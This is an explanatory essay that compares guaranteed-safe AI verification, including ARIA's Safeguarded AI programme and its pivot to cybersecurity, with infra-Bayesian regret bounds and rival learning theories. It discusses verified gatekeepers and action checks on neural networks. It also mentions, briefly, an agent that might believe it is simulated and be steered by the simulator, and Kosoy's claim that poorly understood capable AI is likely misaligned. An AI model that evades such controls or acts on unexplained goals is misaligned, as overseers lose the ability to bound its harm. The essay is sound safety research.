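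In the most informative experiment, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the action with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats whether the world is "safe" or "risky" as Knightian uncertainty, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability that it is risky.

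| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 4 per cent | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian, correct prior | 4 per cent | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian, prior of 1 per cent | 65 per cent | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1 per cent | Infra-Bayesian | 0 per cent | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1 per cent | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5 per cent | 0.4 | 4.8 |

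Caution helped a great deal compared with relying on a badly wrong prior, and made no difference when the prior was right. A second kind of Bayesian agent, which randomly picks a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and acts on it, did almost as badly as the first with the wrong prior.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lost more reward than it saved. The worse action loses 0.4 per step in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent took it 99 times. It earned about 39 units less than the Bayesian agent in a typical run. It avoided a loss of 1,000 in about 1.5 per cent of runs, which saved only about 15 units per run on average.

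The agent behaves this way because it keeps the safe and risky worlds in one set, like a single law that leaves open which world is real. An optimistic learner with two separate laws would try the higher-reward action to find out which law holds, and would sometimes cause the catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time. The experiments therefore show how the worst-case rule behaves in problems with two actions, but they don't test a √T bound or show that anyone can find suitable sets for a complicated environment.

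### Finding the proof

A verified design needs a proof, a specification and a world model. For the delivery robot, all three are small: a list of 100 numbers, a one-line requirement and two ranges. For larger systems, finding the proof used to be a major obstacle by itself. A verifier that examines every state of a model has about a million to check if the model has 20 yes-or-no facts, and more than a quadrillion if it has 50.

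One way around this is to train a neural network to produce a certificate. In the revised thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid, where stability may be too hard to prove directly. The certificate could be a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to each state of the grid. The grid is stable if this number keeps falling until the grid settles. Training a network to find such a function may be feasible even when writing one by hand is not.

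AI systems have also become far better at finding proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science, with a version for the proof checker Lean. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each did the same for VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s. Kosoy and Pathak had proved most of the T^(2/3) bound on their own, and GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their notes.

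Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several recent announcements in software verification. For example, the company Harmonic used its AI agent to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and to prove that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

Better theorem provers do not make a world model more accurate. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from stated definitions and assumptions. VP ≠ VNP is a statement about mathematical objects, so a Lean proof would establish it as long as the definitions were right. But Lean would accept the robot's certificate even if the range for route A were wrong, and finding that error would require accident data, however good the theorem prover. If proofs become easier to produce, most of the remaining work will therefore be in the specification and the model.

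### Writing the specification and building the model

People still have to audit the specification, so Safeguarded AI funds tools that help them write formal requirements and spot edge cases and hidden assumptions. It has also sought social scientists to study how the people a system affects could decide which risks are acceptable. A regulator who receives a valid proof from another organisation still needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use, which Ammann lists as an open problem.

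Building a model can take a lot of human work. On its programme page, ARIA describes a team that studied medicine supply chains and interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building a library and mathematical models of how the chains work.

An AI system can learn a model from data instead, but a model that predicts well on average may still be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the robot's model no longer represents the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses that path. A physics-based simulator can have explicit conditions for its validity, whereas a learned one depends on its training data and how well it generalises.

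*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a 2026 proposal by Florent Delgrange, aims to make learned models suitable for verification. In its example, a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse would get its reward from a formal requirement, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". Learning from such requirements is intractable in general, so Delgrange suggests more limited logics for which it is feasible.

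Verification would continue while the robot learns. The robot would keep every model that fits its data and accept a new policy only if it was an improvement under all of them. This is a worst-case rule like the one for credal sets. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to large environments. The robot would also track how reliable its model is in each part of the warehouse. For example, the model might predict that a shortcut the robot has rarely used is safe, although forklifts sometimes drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is more evidence.

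In an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a small program that describes how the environment seems to work. A verifier would check the program against the requirement and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The robot would then act, collect new observations and repeat the process. Delgrange acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow and errors may build up.

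This is a research agenda, and nobody has built the whole system. It could greatly reduce the labour of writing models, but the verifier checks the program only against the requirement. The system's only information about the warehouse comes from the robot's observations, so if the robot has never seen a forklift in the shortcut, the program may leave forklifts out and still pass every check.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

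Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme, began work in mid-2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. The programme has since dropped much of that plan.

The first change came in November 2025, when the programme cancelled a competition shortly before applications closed. The competition would have given a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, so general models would probably soon have many of the abilities that the money was meant to develop. The programme instead put the money into tools that such models would use to write and check proofs.

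The programme later dropped the next funding round for applications such as energy networks and made cybersecurity its main focus. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that the most dangerous kinds of AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann also wrote that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027.

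According to ARIA's call for proposals, as of December 2026 the programme is funding teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. In 2025, Dalrymple's preferred test case was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires.

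Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the model has much less to cover. Engineers wrote the software and can describe it exactly, which nobody can do for a city's traffic. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems, including a helicopter with people on board, that contained verified components. The components withstood the attacks. They included seL4, the core of an operating system, but no AI.

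ARIA has supported both programmes. It lists Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", now closed, among its funded projects, and Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge its support. The new direction favours verification, but mostly of what AI systems produce. A proof that an AI-written firewall blocks unauthorised traffic does not limit what the AI might do elsewhere.

Some companies are working closer to AI systems. Fonseca mentions SF-Tensor, which is translating Nvidia's low-level programming language for graphics chips into Lean so that it can prove that small programs for those chips are correct. Such proofs could establish that an AI model's arithmetic runs as intended, but not that its answers are true or its actions safe.

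### Frontier language models

Neither kind of bound covers the behaviour of any frontier language model today. Guaranteed-safe bounds require a world model and a specification, and nobody has a pair that covers the open-ended conversations and tasks such a model takes part in. Nor has anyone shown that the methods used to train language models satisfy the conditions of an infra-Bayesian regret theorem.

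A verifier can check a policy regardless of how it was produced. The policy "always take A" gets the same certificate whether an engineer wrote it, a neural network learned it or someone picked it at random. If a neural network is too complicated to analyse, the proof can instead cover a check on its actions and the fallback used when an action fails that check.

A regret theorem depends on how the learner works. Kosoy and Pathak's proof uses their learner's rule for choosing actions and when it enlarges the ellipsoid. If a language model chose the actions instead, it might do as well in practice, but the proof would no longer apply.

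Learning theory can still make limited use of a black box. Suppose the robot runs a standard bandit algorithm with three options: take route A, take route B, or follow a language model's suggestion. However bad the suggestions are, the usual regret bound limits how much worse the robot does than if it had always taken route A, as long as it can continue after every mistake. The bound covers only the algorithm that chooses among the options, so the robot could still follow a disastrous suggestion the first time.

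The two kinds of bound also differ in whether a system needs a new proof when it changes. A regret theorem covers everything its learner will do as it learns, so updates don't require a new proof. A certificate for a neural network applies to only one version, so developers have to verify the network again after further training. If the proof covers only the check on the network's actions, they can replace the network without redoing the proof.

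## Whether rival approaches offer comparable guarantees

In a 2023 overview of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy compared infra-Bayesianism with two other ways to get guarantees without realizability: priors that favour simple hypotheses, and regret bounds that allow every hypothesis to be somewhat wrong. Kosoy could not see at the time how either would reproduce two products of infra-Bayesianism, a result about environments that predict the agent and a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. This is narrower than claiming that no rival matches the guarantees of infra-Bayesian learning theory, and it is hard to find anyone who claims that outright.

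Matolcsi had the impression that Kosoy thought infra-Bayesianism was the best approach available, but agreed that there was no strong evidence yet that it was especially fruitful, and would be happy if someone found a better one.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that researchers had not studied non-realizability much for reinforcement learning. Theories of prediction and classification had covered it far better. Still, some existing theorems already address the problem. Adversarial bandit algorithms, for instance, limit infra-Bayesian regret when there are only a few actions. Kosoy has also said that a theorem by Tian and colleagues about learning to play games amounts to an infra-Bayesian regret bound, although they did not describe it that way.

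### Environments that predict the agent

When Daniel Filan introduced infra-Bayesianism on AXRP (2021), one problem he mentioned was an environment that can simulate the agent's later actions and treat it better or worse now because of them. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A learner can solve the ordinary version by trial and error, because it earns more whenever it takes only one box.

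Other games of this kind are harder. Suppose a customer tosses a fair coin every day. On tails, the customer asks the robot for $1. On heads, the customer gives the robot $10 only if it would have paid on tails. A robot that always pays earns an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50 a day, and one that never pays earns nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learner judges an action by the rewards that follow it. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $1 and brings nothing that day, so the learner refuses.

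An infra-Bayesian law can make the adversary choose the customer's prediction before the coin lands. The law also assigns an infinite reward if the robot ever contradicts the prediction. If the robot always pays, a prediction that it will refuse has a 50 per cent chance of proving false, so the adversary avoids it. The worst case is then $4.50 a day for paying and zero for refusing. Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents provably converge to the best reward in a wide range of repeated games like this, whereas classical reinforcement learners do not.

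One critic objected that the infinite reward builds the answer into the setup. Kosoy replied that a newer version of the theory doesn't need the infinite reward, because a law can give no probability to anything that follows a false prediction. Kosoy also argued that the important point is learning. The usual philosophical treatments assume the agent already knows which game it is playing, but an infra-Bayesian learner can find out.

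The result has an exception when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $10 in the large box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the $10, to leave the $1 in the small box. An agent that would leave the $1 should get $10. But the adversary can wrongly predict that the agent would take both. The large box then stays empty, so the agent never faces the choice that would show the prediction was wrong. Its worst case is therefore only $1.

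A little randomness solves this. If the large box is full by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, false predictions are sometimes exposed, so the adversary has to predict correctly. Kosoy doubts that we should expect an agent to succeed without the randomness. An agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out should drop the hypothesis, so it can't also be required to keep following the policy the hypothesis recommends.

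In one sense, a rival approach can reproduce the result, as Kosoy acknowledges. A standard bandit algorithm can treat each complete policy as a single action and learn which earns most. The coin problem has only two policies, "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails", but a problem with 20 situations and two choices in each has about a million. The usual bound grows as the square root of the product of the number of policies and the number of rounds, so it then rules out nothing for about the first million rounds, or almost 2,900 years at one round a day.

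Kosoy called this blind trial and error and said it misses the point, which is to exploit regularities in the world. That criticism is fair, but Kosoy also acknowledged that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the class of laws that such games require. Eventual success in these games is therefore not unique to infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesianism would stand out if it could learn them quickly, which Kosoy thought very likely to be possible but had not proved.

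### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The second product starts from a weakness in AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, but these describe its own stream of observations. If the delivery robot worked this way, the true hypothesis would have to include the laws of physics and a long address that picks out the robot's camera from everything else in the universe. The address would lower the hypothesis's weight, although physicists don't count such an address when they judge how simple a theory is.

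The address can lead the agent to false conclusions. Early in the agent's life, a program that lists the images so far and then predicts a blank screen forever may be shorter than the true program. Paul Christiano has also argued that such an agent might conclude that it is inside a simulation, because a simulator could put the agent's observations somewhere that takes few words to describe. Whoever ran the simulation could then influence what the agent does.

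In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind Physicalist Superimitation, the agent doesn't need such an address, because it can consider which universes run the computation it consists of. Its goals are also about computations, so they can still apply when its picture of the world changes. For example, an agent that values human happiness would keep that goal after learning that humans are made of atoms, provided that happiness is a matter of which computations take place, which many people would dispute.

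Infra-Bayesian physicalism may well have no equivalent among the alternatives, but so far it offers few guarantees. Matolcsi called it a promising attempt and said there were no real proofs yet. His main objection was that the original version restricts an agent's values so that no computation can count as bad. Such an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because it values the ice cream and gives no weight to the torment. Even if Kosoy's later solution works, physicalism would still need a theorem about how well its agents perform before anyone could compare it with a regret bound or a safety certificate.

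### "The only path"

Supporters of verified designs have made more sweeping claims. In the title of a 2023 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Both also co-wrote the 2024 paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues argue "for the necessity of this approach to AI safety".

Dalrymple and colleagues expect strong guarantees to require a world model once AI systems can substantially help people cause a catastrophe. Their argument for this is mainly their case against relying on tests, plus the claim that powerful AI is itself likely to create conditions nobody has seen before. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of proof.

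Dalrymple and colleagues concede that researchers might extract a readable policy from a neural network and prove directly that it is safe, without a separate world model. They suspect that this would often be harder, because a good policy can be much more complicated than the world it operates in. For example, the axioms of Euclidean geometry fit on a page, but a program that is good at proving theorems from them does not. They say experience will have to show which approach is easier in each field.

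The alternative still needs a world model for some guarantees. Suppose researchers extract the rule "take route A unless it is snowing" from the robot's network. They can then prove that the robot never takes route B on a dry day, but they can't use that proof to limit the risk of accidents until somebody supplies an accident probability for each route. Dalrymple and colleagues also note elsewhere in the paper that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. That is enough for a rule such as "never print the password", but a limit on physical harm requires some description of how actions cause it.

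"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" makes a milder claim in its conclusion than in its abstract. The conclusion says that the guaranteed-safe approach "may be necessary" and recommends it as part of a portfolio that also includes testing and interpretability research.

### Three tests of comparability

Two approaches can both offer guarantees that are useful for different things. To compare them, it helps to ask whether each has a theorem, whether that theorem still holds when the true environment is not among the hypotheses, and whether it puts a limit on harm.

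| | Guaranteed-safe AI | Infra-Bayesian learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a theorem? | Yes, for each policy and model that someone has verified | Yes, for each class of laws that someone has proved learnable, mostly bandits and episodes |
| Does it hold if no hypothesis fully describes the environment? | Yes, if the model's sets of distributions allow what happens | Yes, if at least one law in the class is true |
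| Does it limit harm? | Yes, for any harm in the specification | Only if harm lowers the reward |
| What else does it assume? | The system in use is the one that the proof covers | The learner is the one in the theorem, and no mistake is permanent |
| Which failures does it exclude? | Specified harms that are more probable than the certified limit, including a first accident | Falling far short, over many rounds, of the best worst-case value |
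| Which failures can still happen? | Harms missing from the model or specification, and missed opportunities | Early accidents, harms missing from the reward, and waste of unexplained good luck |

The second row matters most for the claim about rivals, because infra-Bayesian theory was developed to handle non-realizability. A verifier that uses credal sets can handle it too, but unlike the learner, it can't find a suitable set on its own.

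The verifier has the advantage in the third row. Some learning agents also do better there than the infra-Bayesian ones, including the Bayesian guardrail of Bengio and colleagues and the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, both of which can limit the chance of a first disaster. But both need the true theory to be among those they consider, so they fail the test in the second row. Kosoy regards pessimism about traps and infra-Bayesianism as solutions to largely separate problems.

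### Regret bounds for hypotheses that are slightly wrong

*Agnostic* learning theory takes a different approach to non-realizability. It accepts that every hypothesis may be false and asks the learner to do about as well as the closest one allows. In Kosoy's overview, the bound for reinforcement learning has the form

Reg(T) = o(T) + T × inf d(μ, μ\*).

Here μ\* is the true environment, and d(μ, μ\*) measures its distance from a hypothesis μ. "inf d" is the smallest distance from μ\* to any hypothesis in the class, and o(T) stands for anything that grows more slowly than T. If the class contains μ\*, inf d is zero and the formula becomes an ordinary regret bound.

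Suppose the robot's closest hypothesis puts the accident probability on route A at exactly 0.002, when it is really 0.003, and is otherwise correct. One common measure of distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, which here is 0.001. Over a million trips, the second term allows 1,000 units of regret, and the allowance stays at 0.001 per trip however many trips the robot makes. But the bound still limits regret when every hypothesis is slightly false, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner whose laws all have hard limits has no guarantee in that case.

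The agnostic bound does worse when part of the environment is completely unpredictable. Suppose the string in the earlier example, where every second bit is 0 and the learner can't predict the rest, has a million bits. The learner earns 1 for each fixed bit it predicts correctly, so it can earn up to 500,000. If its closest hypothesis treats the other bits as coin tosses, that hypothesis is wrong by 0.5 on each of them, or 0.25 on average over the whole string, so the second term allows 250,000 units of regret. A learner that guessed the fixed bits at random would satisfy that bound. The infra-Bayesian law "every second bit is 0" is exactly true, and low regret under it requires the learner to get nearly all the fixed bits right.

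A better measure of distance might ignore errors that don't affect the reward. Zanette and colleagues proved a bound of this general form, comparing predictions of future reward instead of whole environments. Kosoy cites their theorem as evidence that agnostic reinforcement learning is possible.

Kosoy also found a way to express agnostic learning in infra-Bayesian terms. Each ordinary hypothesis μ becomes a softer law, under which a policy's value is the minimum, over all environments μ′, of

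expected reward in μ′ + d(μ, μ′).

The adversary can now choose any environment, but the agent's reward then includes a bonus equal to that environment's distance from the hypothesis. In the robot's case, raising the accident probability from 0.002 to 0.003 lowers the expected reward from 0.998 to 0.997, and the bonus of 0.001 brings it back to 0.998, so the adversary gains nothing. The robot doesn't receive this bonus in reality, so its guarantee is 0.998 minus the distance, or 0.997.

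According to Kosoy, learning these softer laws is equivalent to agnostic learning of the original hypotheses. The translation is also useful in practice because, as far as Kosoy can tell, a policy that does best on average under an ordinary prior need not satisfy an agnostic bound, but its infra-Bayesian version does.

Agnostic learning is not clearly a rival to infra-Bayesianism. It could be counted as a special case, which would show how general the theory is, but an agnostic theorem proved without any knowledge of infra-Bayesianism gives the same protection. Kosoy also notes that infra-Bayesianism can itself be written as an ordinary game between an agent and an adversary, in which the agent maximises expected utility.

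### Priors that favour simple hypotheses

Another possibility is to keep ordinary probabilities and choose a very good prior. The danger with a poor one is that success on one part of the data can hide failure on another. Suppose a Bayesian predictor has only two hypotheses about a string in which the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are always 1:

- Hypothesis P says that even bits are always 0 and odd bits are coin tosses.
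- Hypothesis Q says that even bits are 0 with probability 0.6 and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.99.

P predicts the even bits perfectly. But it gives each pair of bits a probability of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while Q gives it 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594. If P and Q start out equally probable, Q is about 30 million times as probable as P after 100 pairs. From then on, the predictor gives the next even bit only a 60 per cent chance of being 0, even though every even bit so far has been 0.

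*Solomonoff induction* uses a much larger class, all computer programs that could have produced the data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For the string above, it would soon find a short program that gets every bit right. It has difficulty when the odd bits follow no computable pattern, because then no program can produce the whole string.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that, by a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, the probability that a particular version of Solomonoff induction gives to 0 on the even bits approaches 1, whatever the odd bits are. This rules out a problem Matolcsi had thought conceivable, that the odd bits could mislead the predictor, for instance by spelling out in Morse code that the next even bit will be an exception.

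This guarantee requires neither realizability nor credal sets. It also weakens one argument for infra-Bayesianism, that an ordinary prior loses its guarantees because it must assign odds to bits it can't predict. At least one prior assigns those odds and still learns the regularity.

The theorem does not cover the case where each even bit is 0 with a probability of only 90 per cent, independently of all the others. Matolcsi reported that nobody knew whether the predictor's estimate would always converge to 90 per cent in that case, and guessed that it would but that a proof would be hard. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so any practical version would need its own theorem.

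More importantly for safety, the theorem is about prediction, but an agent has to act, and false predictions of reward might still mislead it. Matolcsi was unsure whether a Solomonoff-style agent would learn to avoid an action that always makes things worse, even in a world where its actions have no influence on what it observes. Posing the question properly would first require removing all the hypotheses that contain traps. For now, this approach passes the second test only for prediction and has no theorem that limits harm.

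### Copying somebody who already copes

*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of brief notes, mentions another way around non-realizability. The world is far too complicated to be one of a learner's hypotheses, but with enough computing power, a human mind might be simple enough to be one. A system that works well only when the truth is among its hypotheses could then learn to imitate a person, and so reason sensibly about a world it could never model directly.

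Kosoy was describing how AI might reach roughly human abilities and then stall for a while, and did not propose imitation as a safety guarantee, but accurate imitation does give a simple bound. Suppose that in every situation the person might face, the probability of any choice by the copy is within 0.0001 of the person's. Over 1,000 actions, the chance that the copy ever departs from what the person would have done is at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10 per cent. If the person has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the copy's chance is at most 11 per cent.

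The bound holds in any environment, including those with traps, because it compares the copy with the person and requires no model of the world. In theory, it therefore passes all three tests. Its weak point is the figure of 0.0001, because good imitation on training examples doesn't establish it for rare situations, where a departure from the person's behavior could matter most. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the copy will do any better than the person.

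### How much the general guarantees are worth

After examining these alternatives, Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments were "pretty weak", but that the theory might be getting closer to the problem. In a less technical review, Matolcsi added that one could rarely prove a desirable property for infra-Bayesian agents that one could not also prove for AIXI. Matolcsi did not find this surprising, since basically two people had worked on a hard problem for a few years. Matolcsi advised newcomers to try to develop their own theory first.

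Matolcsi wrote before Kosoy's thesis appeared. Kosoy, Appel and Pathak have since given explicit regret bounds and, for one narrow class of laws, an efficient algorithm. Their work answers Matolcsi's complaint about the shortage of results, but his complaint about general environments still seems right. The newer theorems still apply to particular classes of laws, and nobody has shown that any of those classes describes the world well enough to rule out behaviour like touching the hot stove.

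Matolcsi also doubted that better theorems would help much with real systems. The case for studying ideal agents is that capable systems often approximate them. For example, one can prove that a perfect chess player never falls for the four-move checkmate that beginners try, and then expect a strong program to avoid it too. Matolcsi's counterexample was Napoleon, who had goals and responded to evidence, but whose opponents would have gained nothing from knowing whether he was closer to a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian agent. Matolcsi expected the first transformative AI systems to be similarly messy.

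Kosoy replies to such doubts that nobody can judge the options properly without a theory of agents. Kosoy argues that if an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand, it is probably too limited to protect humanity from other AI. If it has that aspect and nobody knows why, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make designers miss it. Kosoy said that justifying switching on a very powerful AI would take a lot of detailed mathematical theory, with experiments and other sciences confirming its assumptions.

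This is a strong argument for an AI that has to act on its own across the whole world. It is weaker for more limited systems, because a verifier can check a policy or a program without a theory of the AI that produced it. The argument is also a reason to value the theory if it were finished, but it doesn't show that the present theorems offer more than rival approaches.

The answer also depends on how much time there is. In a 2025 discussion, Kosoy thought any method was unlikely to make much difference to the risk within two years, but that it was more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. Kosoy's idea of a finished theory was something like information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems, or complexity theory, which is useful although many of its central conjectures remain unproved.
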